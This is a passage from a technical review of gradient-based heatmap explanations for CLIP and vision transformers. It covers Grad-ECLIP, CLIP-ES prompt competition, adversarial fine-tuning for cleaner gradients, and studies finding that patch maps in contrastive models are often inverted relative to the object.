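A flat order should slow insertion too, but only slightly when recognition requires most of the object. In that case, a map that only finds the object does almost as well on insertion as one that also ranks its parts correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog has five parts of equal size. The head provides 4 units of evidence and each other part provides 1, and CLIP needs 7 of the 8 units to name the breed. If a map ranks the head first, deleting one part prevents recognition. With a flat map, the parts are deleted in an arbitrary order, and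 preventing recognition takes 1.8 deletions on average, which is 80% more. For insertion, the ranked map needs four parts to reach 7 units. The flat map also needs four, or five if the head comes last, so its average is 4.2, only 5% more.

This may be why CLIP Surgery's strong insertion results don't extend to COCO. In caption retrieval, several objects and their surroundings can matter, so finding one region isn't enough. On COCO image retrieval, CLIP Surgery scored 14.2% on insertion, the same as MaskCLIP and less than Grad-ECLIP's 15.8%.

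In the localisation columns, the methods rank differently depending on the measure. CLIP Surgery has the highest IoU because its heatmap fills the object's outline, but the peak of Grad-ECLIP's heatmap falls on the object far more often.

### How much of the map still describes CLIP

The loosened weights produce the best difference between insertion and deletion in the table, which is puzzling because the model never uses these weights. Zhao and colleagues derive a map that uses the softmax weights and describe it as equivalent to the last layer's attention map, which has the worst difference.

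The large tokens in plain background patches could explain this. They draw much of the class token's attention, so a map with the softmax weights would correctly peak at those patches, even though their pixels matter little. Deletion tests remove pixels, so a map that plays down such peaks scores better. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but computing both maps on a CLIP model with registers would be an easy way to do so.

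If this is right, the loosened weights make the map better at showing which pixels matter but less accurate as a description of the last layer's computation. A user who wants to know where to change the photograph may accept this, but the evidence for the map is then the deletion and insertion results, since the derivation no longer justifies it.

Zhao and colleagues also change the attention heads, so the maps reflect the original CLIP even less closely. Each layer of ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads, and each head computes its own softmax from a twelfth of the channels. To draw the maps, Zhao and colleagues run the model with a single head over all channels, which it never had in training. This changes $o$ and therefore the score whose gradient they take. They criticise CLIP Surgery for modifying the original architecture, but the same objection applies to their own, smaller modification.

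Using a single head may cause part of the sparseness that the loosened weights correct. Its dot product is the sum of the 12 heads' dot products, but the divisor grows only by $\sqrt{12}$. If all heads had the same similarities, the differences between patches' scores would become $12/\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$ times as large. A patch with 2.7 times the weight of its neighbour in the original model would then have 32 times its neighbour's weight. The effect is smaller in practice because real heads differ.

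Using a single head also removes some of the highlighting around the named object that appeared in maps made with the original 12 heads. Maps for individual heads highlighted different regions, and Zhao and colleagues infer that the separate heads help the model encode context. They prefer the single-head map because it shows the object more clearly. But if CLIP's separate heads do collect evidence from the surroundings, the 12-head map shows the model's use of context more accurately.

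Adding the maps of earlier layers made Grad-ECLIP's image explanations worse on COCO image retrieval. The difference between insertion and deletion was 3.3 points with the last layer alone, 2.7 with the last two, −4.4 with four and −14.7 with all twelve. The derivation treats the score as a sum over all layers, so including more of them should have made the explanation more complete. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to noise from early layers, which contain less semantic information. The rescaling could also contribute, because it stretches the weights to the same range in every layer, however little that layer adds to the score. For the text encoder, where the same method marks important words, using the last eight layers gave the best result.

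A user study gives limited evidence that Grad-ECLIP's maps help people predict CLIP's behaviour. For each photograph, 34 participants guessed which of two captions would get the higher match score. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. Everyone did the five photographs without maps first, so some of the gain could come from practice. The reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066. The study didn't include maps from any other method, so it can't show whether Grad-ECLIP's maps are more helpful than Grad-CAM's.

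### Letting prompts compete

All the maps so far explain the match between an image and one text. In *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed CLIP-ES, which explains the probability that CLIP assigns to one prompt among several. They wanted to outline objects in training images labelled only with the objects' names. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps for "boat" often covered the water too, and maps for "person" could cover a cow in the same picture.

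Let $s_j$ be the match score of prompt $j$, $\hat u$ and $\hat t_j$ the image and text embeddings scaled to length one, and $\kappa$ CLIP's multiplier. The probability of prompt $c$ and its dependence on each score are

$$p_c=\frac{e^{\kappa s_c}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa s_j}},\qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial s_c}=\kappa\,p_c(1-p_c),\qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial s_j}=-\kappa\,p_c\,p_j\quad(j\neq c)$$

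Each score is the dot product $\hat u\cdot\hat t_j$, so its gradient with respect to $\hat u$ is simply $\hat t_j$. Adding up the effects through all the scores gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial\hat u}=\kappa\,p_c\Big(\hat t_c-\sum_j p_j\,\hat t_j\Big)$$

For the plain match score, this gradient would be $\hat t_c$ alone. The softmax subtracts from it the average of all the prompt vectors, weighted by their probabilities. CLIP Surgery similarly subtracts features common to all classes, but it weights the classes nearly equally, whereas the closest competing prompts can dominate the softmax average.

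In a two-dimensional example, "boat" is (0.9, 0.4) and "water" is (0.9, −0.4), both close to length one. The first coordinate stands for what the two texts share, such as an association with pictures taken on a lake. If both prompts have a probability of 0.5, their average is (0.9, 0). Subtracting it from "boat" removes the shared part and leaves (0, 0.4).

Now take a patch on the boat with content (0.5, 0.3) and a patch of water with content (0.8, −0.2). Their dot products with the original "boat" vector are 0.57 and 0.64, so the water is brighter than the boat. With (0, 0.4), they are 0.12 and −0.08. The ReLU sets the water to zero and only the boat remains. (The example applies the gradient directly to the patches and leaves out the layers in between.)

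With these two prompts, the gradient is $(0,\;0.8\,\kappa\,p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of "boat". Its length is 0.2κ at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0079κ at 0.99, about 25 times less. As $p$ approaches 1, small changes in the image have less and less effect on the probability, and the gradient shrinks toward zero. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 hides this because the gradient's direction stays the same. The map for a near-certain boat therefore looks as bright as the map for an undecided case, until the gradient is so small that rounding errors dominate.

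This is a problem in pictures with several objects. If "person" gets a probability of 0.99, a cow in the same picture gets at most 0.01, and both gradients are small. Lin and colleagues found that prompt wordings tended to give better maps when they spread the probability more evenly over the objects present. They compared 20 wordings and chose "a clean origami", followed by the class name, because it gave the most even probabilities. Averaging over many wordings helps CLIP classify ImageNet pictures, but it was not the best choice for these maps.

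### What each change in CLIP-ES contributed

The competing prompts included the 20 object classes in VOC 2012 and 25 background terms that the team chose, such as "water", "river", "railway", "grass" and "sky". The table shows the mean IoU on the VOC training images for ViT-B/16.

| Version | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|
| No competition between prompts | 49.4 |
| Competition among the 20 object names | 53.3 |
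| Competition with background terms as well | 58.6 |
| As above, but with CLIP's class token | 43.8 |
| Full competition, then refinement by attention between patches | 70.8 |
| As above, then alignment with edges in the image | 75.0 |

The background terms helped most where an object has a typical setting. The IoU for "train" rose from 43.8% without competition to 57.5% with it, and the IoU for "boat" rose by 22.8 points. Maps for "person" tended to cover only the face, and changing the object's name in the prompt to "person with clothes, people, human" raised the IoU from 43.6% to 51.6%.

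Lin and colleagues got a larger effect by using the average of the patch tokens, instead of the class token, as the image embedding when computing the scores. Going back to the class token lowered the result by 14.8 points, whereas competition between prompts had added 9.2. They suggest that the class token concentrates on the patches that contribute most, while an average treats all patches equally. But CLIP's training fitted only the class token to the texts. The maps from CLIP-ES are therefore more complete partly because they explain a different score, a probability calculated from an image embedding that CLIP doesn't use.

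Refinement changed the maps even more. It spreads each highlight to other patches that attend to the highlighted ones, within a box around the original highlight. Refinement and the final alignment with edges added 16.4 points without providing new evidence about what affects the score. Both steps are useful for segmentation, where only the outline matters. Lin and colleagues trained a segmentation network on the finished outlines, but its score of 73.8% on the VOC validation images doesn't measure the quality of a heatmap. The same is true of the 76.4% that *Frozen CLIP* (2024) later reported with a network built on CLIP's frozen features.

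Adding competing prompts also changes what a map explains. The plain map for "boat" explains how well the image matches "boat", while the map with competitors explains why the answer is "boat" rather than "water" or "river". If water raises the scores for "boat" and "water" by the same amount, it doesn't affect the choice between them, so a faithful map of the probability leaves it out. The match score for "boat" still depends on the water, however, so if adding "water" to the list makes a bright patch of water disappear, that isn't evidence that the original map was wrong.

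The heatmap also depends on which competing prompts the user lists. Adding "railway" improves the map for a train, but the user has to think of that word first. When an object is unfamiliar and its typical background is unknown, the user may not know which prompt to add.

### One name for many computations

Both teams use the term Grad-CAM for different computations on vision transformers. Zhao and colleagues apply it to a cosine similarity calculated from CLIP's class token, while Lin and colleagues apply it to a probability calculated from averaged patch tokens. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found that such variation is common and that most papers don't describe it.

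They searched the proceedings of the main computer vision conferences and of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, as well as the journal *IEEE Access*, for papers published since 2021. Of about 550 candidates, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a vision transformer, and 54 of these dealt with models that combine images and language. The team then recorded how each paper justified using the method.

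| Source given for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only work on convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification or an explicit source for transformers | 26 |
| Work on transformers, without saying whether the paper follows it | 18 |
| Only a software library | 17 |
| None | 13 |

The team identified 13 different methods, including CLIP-ES, among the 26 papers with a justification or an explicit source. The corpus covers only some publication venues, so the shares may differ in others.

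The obvious place to read the activations in a convolutional network is the last grid of features. Wall and colleagues list six candidates in a transformer layer, from the normalised tokens at the start to the attention matrix and the finished output. The weights can come from the gradient at the class token or from the average over the patches. Across the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, these choices give 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 maps, not counting attention maps without gradients.

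The team drew these maps for one photograph of a terrier that an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier had labelled correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some were almost inverted. In the last layer, maps weighted by patch gradients could be nearly blank, because the classifier uses only the class token. Middle layers often gave the most plausible maps. The example shows that a scattered or inverted map can result from the choice of layer and weighting, even when the model, image and class stay the same. One photograph isn't enough to tell how common each outcome is, and the team doesn't claim that any version is more faithful than the others.

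This freedom also makes a good map weaker evidence, because an author who tries several layers and publishes the one that highlights the dog has selected the map for its appearance. Wall and colleagues ask authors to state which features they used, which score they differentiated, how they combined heads and tokens, and how they arranged the result into a grid. For CLIP, the description should also include the list of competing prompts and any change to the attention heads.

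### Larger models

Larger models did not reliably produce heatmaps with better localisation in a May 2026 study of ordinary classifiers by Cedro and Chlebus, so using a larger model may not reduce the need for care with the formula. They compared models of different sizes within the ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer families in 90 statistical tests, using five heatmap methods, three datasets and two measures of localisation. The largest model was significantly the best in 11 tests. Another 31 tests found a significant difference, but a smaller model matched or beat the largest, and the remaining 48 found no significant difference. Most of the differences were small.

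One measure selects the heatmap's highest-valued pixels, as many as there are pixels in the object, and calculates the share that fall on the object. A random map would score about 30% on the pet photographs, because the animal covers that share of the image on average. Grad-CAM scored 31.3% on ViT-B/16 and 31.5% on ViT-L/16, which has three and a half times as many parameters. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, much smaller than either, scored 45.8%.

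The transformer figures may reflect the choice of layer more than the size of the model. Cedro and Chlebus read the tokens at a normalisation step after the last exchange of information between patches. If the classifier uses only the class token, Grad-CAM has no patch gradients there, whatever the model's size. Their other four methods, which don't depend on this choice of layer, didn't consistently favour the larger transformer either.

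The study didn't include CLIP, but the similarity maps Li and colleagues measured agree with its findings. On three of their four datasets, the maps from CLIP's ViT-L/14 favoured the background more strongly than those from the smaller ViT-B/16.

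## Retraining the image encoder to obtain cleaner gradients

Grad-ECLIP and CLIP-ES change how the heatmap is calculated and leave CLIP's weights alone. *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the usual heatmap formulas and retrains the image encoder.

The simplest map is the raw input gradient, which shows how fast the match score changes with each pixel value. Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP stop at a late layer, but a raw gradient passes back through the whole encoder. On the original CLIP, it looks like random speckle and hardly changes with the prompt. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) also found meaningless raw gradients in ViT-B/32, with a blocky pattern that they attribute to the transformer architecture.

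### Why a correct gradient can look random

A gradient describes the effect of an extremely small change. Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ runs from 0 to 1 and the score is $0.2x+0.001\sin(1000x)$. The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.001, so brightening the pixel from 0 to 1 raises the score by about 0.2. But the slope is $0.2+\cos(1000x)$, which can go from 1.2 to −0.8 within a single brightness level of 1/255. The gradient at the pixel's value therefore depends mostly on the sine term. If thousands of pixels have terms like this, the heatmap looks random even though every gradient in it is correct.

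Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on such swings for a model with one layer, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$:

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The more sharply $H$ bends, the more the gradient can differ between two nearly identical images. CLIP has many layers, so the formula only illustrates the problem.

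Small changes to an image can change CLIP's score sharply. When Gong and colleagues changed each colour value by at most 2/255, choosing the changes that did the most harm, the average accuracy of ViT-L/14 on 13 datasets fell from 72.95% to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 9/255 also changed Grad-CAM's maps, which had a structural similarity of only 70.58% to the maps made without noise, where 100% means identical.

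The weak influence of the prompt probably has a related cause. By the chain rule, the raw gradient is

$$\nabla_x s=\frac{1}{\lVert u\rVert}\,J^{\top}(\hat t-s\,\hat u)$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the image embedding with respect to the pixels and is the same for every prompt. Suppose the encoder reacts 100 times as strongly to one pixel pattern, A, as to another, B. If the bracket is (0.5, 0.6) for "dog" and (0.5, −0.6) for "cat", the gradients are 50A + 0.6B and 50A − 0.6B. The two maps look the same although the prompts differ clearly. Gong and colleagues report the effect but don't test this explanation.

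*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out that it is an open question whether the speckle in gradient maps comes from the model or the method. For CLIP, an experiment by Ganz and Elad suggests that much of it comes from the model. They used CLIP's gradients to adjust the curves of a drawing to match a prompt, without the random image changes that normally stabilise the process. Another CLIP model then chose a prompt for each drawing from a list of 100. It chose correctly for 1% of the drawings, the same as guessing. When the drawings were made with gradients from an encoder trained to resist small disturbances, it chose correctly for 32%.

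SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, which cancels some of the ripples. Ganz and Elad found that smoothing the original CLIP with noise reduced the blocky pattern and made the gradients match the prompt somewhat better, but retraining helped more.

### Training the encoder to resist small disturbances

Adversarial fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on images altered to mislead it. The version by Gong and colleagues needs no captions:

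1. The original encoder processes an image, and the software stores the embedding.
2. The software adds slight random noise to the image and searches in ten steps for a further disturbance that moves the embedding as far as possible from the stored one. No colour value may change by more than a limit $\epsilon$, normally 4/255.
3. An update to the encoder's weights brings the embedding of the disturbed image back towards the stored one.
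4. The procedure repeats for two passes through the ImageNet training images.

With $\hat u_0$ for the original embedding, $\hat u_\theta$ for that of the encoder in training, $z$ for the noise and $\delta$ for the disturbance, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_x\max_\delta\Big[\tfrac12\lVert\hat u_\theta(x+z+\delta)-\hat u_0(x)\rVert^2-h(\delta)\Big]$$

The penalty $h(\delta)$ is $\frac{\eta}{2\epsilon}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ within the limit and infinite beyond it. Text embeddings have length one, so no prompt's score can change by more than the distance the image embedding moves. Keeping the image embedding fixed therefore preserves the scores of all prompts, and the original text encoder remains usable.

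A first-order expansion shows why this should clean up the gradients. For one prompt, let $r$ be the gap between the current score and the original score, and $g$ the gradient of the current score (averaged over the noise). A small disturbance changes half the squared gap by about $r\,g\cdot\delta$. The worst disturbance then adds

$$\max_\delta\big[r\,g\cdot\delta-h(\delta)\big]=\epsilon\sum_i H_\eta(r g_i),\qquad H_\eta(v)=\begin{cases}v^2/(2\eta)&|v|\le\eta\\|v|-\eta/2&|v|>\eta\end{cases}$$

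Above the small threshold $\eta$, the penalty grows with the sum of the absolute gradients, so many small values can incur a larger penalty than a few large ones. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. One gradient might be 0.001 at all of them, and another 0.01 at 1,000 of them and zero elsewhere. The two gradients have similar lengths, 0.39 and 0.32, so random noise affects both scores about equally. But in the linear estimate, a worst-case change of 4/255 per value shifts the first score by 2.36 and the second by only 0.16. Training against such changes should therefore favour sparse gradients.

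The proof behind this expansion is weaker than it looks. Gong and colleagues show that the worst disturbance in the expansion differs from the true one by at most $5/(2\mu\sigma^2)$ times its length, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\mu$ is $\eta/\epsilon$ for this $h$. Their main settings, $\sigma=\eta=1/255$ and $\epsilon=4/255$, give a factor of about 650,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. The conclusion is still plausible. The term that the expansion omits, $\frac12(g\cdot\delta)^2$, can also grow much larger for dense gradients, but the case for the method has to rest on the experiments.

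### The pointing game before and after

Gong and colleagues used ViT-B/16 and the same 12,419 outlined ImageNet photographs as the Grad-ECLIP tests. They also trained a linear classifier on the image embeddings (linear probing) and explained its score instead of the match with a text.

| Heatmap on ViT-B/16 | Pointing game, original (%) | Pointing game, retrained (%) | IoU, original (%) | IoU, retrained (%) |
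|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 25.77 | 71.15 | 2.16 | 4.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 51.00 | 73.98 | 16.19 | 19.39 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.61 | 87.40 | 25.70 | 27.97 |
| Raw gradient, linear probing | 27.75 | 65.79 | 2.51 | 4.06 |
| Grad-CAM, linear probing | 33.29 | 33.59 | 9.89 | 10.62 |

Retraining greatly improved the raw gradient. The pixel accuracies in the same test suggest that the objects cover about a third of the image on average, so the original raw gradient was no better at finding them than picking a pixel at random. The IoU was low after retraining, probably because the new maps mark an object with scattered dots that don't fill its outline.

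Even without retraining, the model scores between 26% and 87%, depending on the heatmap method. Grad-ECLIP, which traces gradients back only to a late layer, gains less than a percentage point from retraining. Most of the roughness in the raw gradient therefore seems to arise between the pixels and the late layers.

Implementation matters as much as retraining. For the original ViT-B/16 on these photographs, Zhao and colleagues reported 18.5% for Grad-CAM, while Gong and colleagues reported 51.00%. This 32.5-point difference exceeds the 23 points Grad-CAM gained from retraining.

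Grad-CAM results barely changed under linear probing, although Gong and colleagues describe the improvement as independent of the explanation method. A smoother encoder apparently doesn't guarantee a better map when the final score changes. Retraining also left many of the large background tokens in place. In LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP's image encoder, the pointing score of the attention maps rose from 5.56% to 7.64%, or from 8 hits to 11 on a test of 144 images.

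The raw gradient also did much worse on the larger ViT-L/14, scoring 28.88% after caption-free fine-tuning on COCO. Fine-tuning with the captions raised this score to 49.10% but lowered average accuracy on other datasets from 57.54% to 48.89%.

The penalty for dense gradients contributes little compared with adversarial training in general. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, a similar caption-free method for protecting CLIP against attacks. In a direct comparison, FARE scored 30.06% with the raw gradient and 70.05% with Grad-CAM, while the newer method scored 33.19% and 74.31%.

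### Removing pixels and training again

Gong and colleagues also ran a remove-and-retrain test. They deleted the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trained networks on what was left and measured their accuracy. Accuracy fell faster when maps from the retrained CLIP were used to rank the pixels, for both raw gradients and Grad-CAM. This held on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and on two datasets not used for fine-tuning, one of birds and one of general objects.

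The altered images are familiar to the networks in this test, unlike in ordinary deletion tests. But the test measures whether the deleted pixels help a newly trained network recognise the class, not whether CLIP used them. A person could outline the bird in every photograph and do well on it without knowing anything about CLIP.

A small user study has the same limitation. Twenty participants saw four Grad-CAM maps per photograph, without class names, and guessed which map belonged to the true class. When CLIP had misclassified the photograph, participants were right 40% of the time with the original encoder's maps and 65% with the retrained encoder's. Each figure is based on five photographs. The cleaner maps helped people identify the true class when the model had predicted another, so they were poor guides to the model's decision.

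### The cost, and a different model

Gong and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on ViT-L/14, not on the ViT-B/16 from the pointing-game table.

| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on 13 other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.90 | 72.95 |
| Retrained, limit 1/255 | 75.92 | 70.11 |
| Retrained, limit 2/255 | 74.60 | 67.06 |
| Retrained, limit 4/255 | 70.88 | 60.99 |

At the weakest setting, most of the average loss comes from one dataset of satellite images, where accuracy fell from 62.65% to 31.61%. The only evidence that this setting already cleans up the maps is a set of example pictures, since the pointing-game results come from the strongest setting in the table.

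The retrained encoder is a different model, so its clean map doesn't explain the original's decisions. CLIP Surgery keeps the original match score, but adversarial fine-tuning changes some of the answers. Even where both encoders give the same answer, they may reach it from different features. Disturbances of 2/255 reduce the original's accuracy to zero, while the most strongly retrained encoder still averages 46.30%. Gong and colleagues interpret the original's speckle as a sign that it relies on patterns people can't make out. If they are right, the speckled map reflected the original's actual behaviour, which retraining removed. A user who wants clean maps can deploy the retrained encoder and explain its decisions instead, but has to accept lower accuracy on undisturbed images.

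Cleaner maps from adversarial training are not always more faithful, even to the retrained model. Bhusal and colleagues tested ordinary convolutional classifiers by removing pixels in order of their raw gradient. On ImageNette, the faithfulness score was 0.13 with both normal and adversarial training. Adversarial training changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on one of the two datasets that supplied images for their user study, and from 0.20 to 0.23 on the other. The study's 65 participants nevertheless gave an average trust rating of 3.08 out of 5 when they saw the adversarially trained models' maps, up from 2.02 with normal training.

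### Are false negatives to blame?

Gong and colleagues attribute CLIP's roughness partly to the transformer architecture and partly to false negatives, which are images and texts from different pairs that still match. If a batch contains two photographs of dogs on beaches, the contrastive loss pushes each photograph away from the other's caption, even though both captions may fit both photographs. In principle, the encoder could separate such pairs only by reacting strongly to tiny differences.

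None of their experiments isolates false negatives as the cause of rough gradients. Adversarial fine-tuning smooths the encoder regardless of what made it rough, so its success isn't evidence for or against this cause. In one of their experiments, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, without a contrastive loss, also had noisy maps that fine-tuning cleaned up. This weakens the hypothesis, since false negatives can't be necessary for rough gradients, though they could still make CLIP's worse.

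Recent work on false negatives mostly doesn't isolate their effect on heatmaps. *FALCON* (2025) selects training batches with fewer misleading negatives, but tests the resulting models on downstream tasks rather than heatmaps. *SentZero* (2026), a model for chest X-rays, pulls the best-matching image patches towards sentences from other patients' reports that also apply to the image. This teaches the model about location directly, so better heatmaps wouldn't show that false negatives had caused the scattered ones.

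*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test. A sentence such as "no pleural effusion" is true of many X-rays in a batch, but the standard loss treats only its original X-ray as a match. If four texts fit an image equally well, a model that uses only the medical facts gives each a probability of 1/4, for a loss of $\log 4\approx1.39$. It can reduce the loss further only by using clues such as wording or marks on the image. Gao and colleagues counted every text whose findings agree with the image as a match, and kept the encoders, data and training schedule the same. With single sentences as texts, the pointing-game score rose from 30.7% to 41.6%.

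This is good evidence that false negatives can harm localisation, but not that they cause rough gradients. The study used similarity heatmaps and didn't measure raw gradients. During standard training, the highlights for an enlarged heart moved from the heart to markers and medical devices. The model seems to have learned to rely on the wrong objects, and even a perfectly smooth gradient would show that.

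It is also unclear how far the result applies to CLIP. Gao and colleagues assume that web captions rarely fit other images, which would make the bias nearly vanish on web data. But CLIP's batches contain 32,768 pairs, so if even one in 10,000 of the other captions fitted a given image, each image would have about three false negatives per batch. By their formula, the misleading part of the loss gradient at the start of training would then have about 3.3 times the squared length of the useful part. Settling the question would require training two CLIP models on the same web data, one with corrected targets and one without, and comparing their raw gradients.

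## Identical predictions with opposite maps in the 2026 patch-decoding study

In *The Explainability Illusion* (October 2026), Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli proved that a transformer can make the best possible predictions while its map favours the object, favours the background or is almost flat. They questioned the assumption, made by most methods for repairing CLIP's patch maps, that the patches on an object ought to match the object's name. They also compared the maps of 25 vision transformer classifiers and 26 contrastive image-text models, and trained more than 400 small transformers on artificial images.

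### Counting aligned images

Patch decoding treats each patch token as if it were the final class token. For CLIP, this gives the patch similarity map. For a classifier, it applies the classification layer to each patch token and records the score of the correct class. The idea comes from the Logit Lens, a method for reading the intermediate states of language models.

For each photograph $I$, the team averaged the scores of the patches on the object, $S_{\text{obj}}$, and those of all other patches, $S_{\text{bg}}$. A patch belonged to the object if more than half of its pixels lay inside the object's outline. The measure is the share of images in which the object has the higher average:

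$$\mathcal A=\frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\text{obj}}>S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

A model is aligned if $\mathcal A$ is at least two thirds and inverted if it is below one third. Schaffer and colleagues call the models in between "unexplainable" because their maps don't consistently separate object from background. They also call a single map unexplainable if it is flat, with nearly equal averages for object and background.

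This measure doesn't depend on the size of the difference between the object and background averages, unlike the foreground-background score contrast in the CLIP Surgery experiments. An image with averages of 0.21 on the object and 0.22 on the background counts as much as one with 0.10 and 0.30. A middling $\mathcal A$ therefore doesn't show that a model's maps are flat, since half of them could have much higher averages on the object and the other half much higher averages on the background.

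The team normally read the tokens one layer before the last, because training doesn't adjust final patch tokens that don't affect the model's output. They repeated the measurement at the last layer, where most patch similarity maps come from.

### Classifiers and contrastive models

Of the 25 classifiers, 17 had an $\mathcal A$ above 90%. All 26 contrastive models were below 25%, and all but one were below 14%. The table shows some of the results on PartImageNet++, a set of photographs with outlined objects.

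| Model | One layer before the last (%) | Last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 classifier, usual training | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier, sharpness-aware training | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| DeiT-B/16 classifier | 92.2 | 95.1 |
| DeiT-S/16 classifier | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| CLIP-B/32 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 | 14.3 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5 | 14.6 |

Random scores would give about 50%, so CLIP-B/16's 2.0% means that its maps contain a lot of information about where the object is, but with the wrong sign. In all three of OpenAI's models, this inversion is stronger before the last layer than after it, so it can't originate in the last attention layer's untrained patch queries, which Zhou and colleagues blamed for poor maps.

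The two ViT-B/16 classifiers in the table have opposite maps, although both learned from ImageNet and their accuracy on the test photographs is nearly the same. Accuracy is 91.9% with the usual training and 92.4% with sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The DeiT classifiers show a similar reversal between sizes. The maps from DeiT-S/16 are inverted in nearly every image, but the model still labels 90.6% of the photographs correctly.

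A model can also be in different regimes for different classes. At the last layer, DINOv2-L/14 is in the middle range overall, but its maps are aligned for non-animals and in the middle range for animals. One layer earlier, its maps are inverted for animals and in the middle range for non-animals. A user who only wants maps of animals would not see this from an overall score.

CLIP's softmax loss can't be the only cause of the contrast with classifiers, because a model trained with SigLIP's sigmoid loss also produced inverted maps. The softmax makes all the captions in a batch compete for each image, while the sigmoid loss treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. The published SigLIP encoders have no class token, so Schaffer and colleagues trained their own ViT-B/32 version with one, using 400 million image-text pairs.

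The result is weaker evidence about whether the softmax contributes. The closest model with a softmax loss, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on the same dataset for about as many passes, had an $\mathcal A$ of 5.7%, compared with 22.5% for SigLIP. But each figure comes from one training run, and the team chose some optimiser settings specifically for SigLIP. Both losses also train the model to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, so the experiment doesn't rule out contrastive training in general. The wider comparison doesn't rule it out either, because the contrastive models were trained on captioned web images and most of the classifiers on labelled photographs. Separating the effect of the training method from that of the data would require a classifier and a contrastive model trained on the same images.

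More training data doesn't remove the inversion. All 29 OpenCLIP models tested, which varied in size, dataset and training length, were inverted, with values from 2.0% to 13.8%. The team sees a clear trend towards stronger inversion with more data and longer training, apart from seven runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. The figures support this for ViT-B/16 but not for ViT-L/14, which had none of those seven runs. With 80 million training pairs, the value for ViT-L/14 fell from 12.1% to 2.5% and then rose to 7.0% as training got longer. At the last layer, the ViT-B/16 trained on 2 billion pairs also moved against the trend, from 4.4% to 15.2%.

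### Objects planted in noise

In photographs, it is hard to know whether an inverted map reflects the model's use of context. *The Explainability Illusion* uses artificial images to rule out that explanation. Each is 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 by 8 object placed at a random position. The noise is independent of the object, so the background contains no information about the right answer.

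The team trained two kinds of 12-layer transformer on such images. The classifiers had to identify which of 10 or 20 classes an object came from, where each class was a cloud of random patterns around its own average pattern. The contrastive models had to match each image with a second vector, which stood for the caption. The software generated object and caption from the same hidden vector $w$:

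$$x=a_x w+\varepsilon_x,\qquad y=a_y V w+\varepsilon_y$$

Here $x$ is the object, $y$ is the caption, $V$ reduces $w$ to the length of the caption, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. The numbers $a_x$ and $a_y$ control how closely the object and caption are related.

The setting with the largest effect was the object's strength relative to the background, measured as the ratio of the object's typical pixel variation to the background's. At a ratio of 1, the object varies as much as the noise around it and is hard to pick out.

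| Object compared with background | Most classifiers | Most contrastive models |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | Aligned | Inverted |
| About equally strong | In the middle range | Aligned |
| Much stronger | Inverted | Inverted |

The study doesn't explain why the ratio has this effect. Only the first row matches the usual pattern among real models, in which classifiers are aligned and contrastive models are inverted. Nobody has shown that objects in photographs are weaker than their backgrounds in this sense, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

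Runs with the same ratio could also turn out differently. The team trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, and in one contrastive configuration, each run ended in a different regime. In another, where the object was 1.25 times as strong as the background and most models were aligned, one of the three runs was inverted. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well. The team left out 11 of 243 contrastive runs because training didn't converge.

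These experiments are the best evidence that an inverted map does not necessarily mean the model relies on the background. Almost all the classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy at the extreme ratios, where the maps were most clearly aligned or inverted. The noise could not have helped them, so their correct answers must have come from the object, even when the map was brighter everywhere else. Background tokens can still contain information about the object, because attention moves content between patches.

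The differences between random seeds are also a reason for caution when comparing published models. If the seed alone can change the regime of a small transformer, the difference between DeiT-S and DeiT-B may not be due to size. Retraining both models several times would show whether it is, but the study includes only one published version of each.

### One optimal classifier with three kinds of map

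The theorem concerns an even simpler image, a row of $N$ numbers. One number, at a random position, comes from an object of class $i$ and has a normal distribution that depends on the class. All the others are background noise with a mean of zero. Let $f_i$ be the probability density of an object of class $i$ and $f_0$ that of the background. The evidence for class $i$ at position $n$ is the ratio

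$$e_{i,n}=\frac{f_i(z_n)}{f_0(z_n)}$$

An evidence value of 6 means that the number at this position is six times as probable under the class as under the background. The object could be anywhere, so the best possible classifier adds up the evidence over all positions. With $\pi_i$ for the share of images that contain class $i$, Bayes' rule gives

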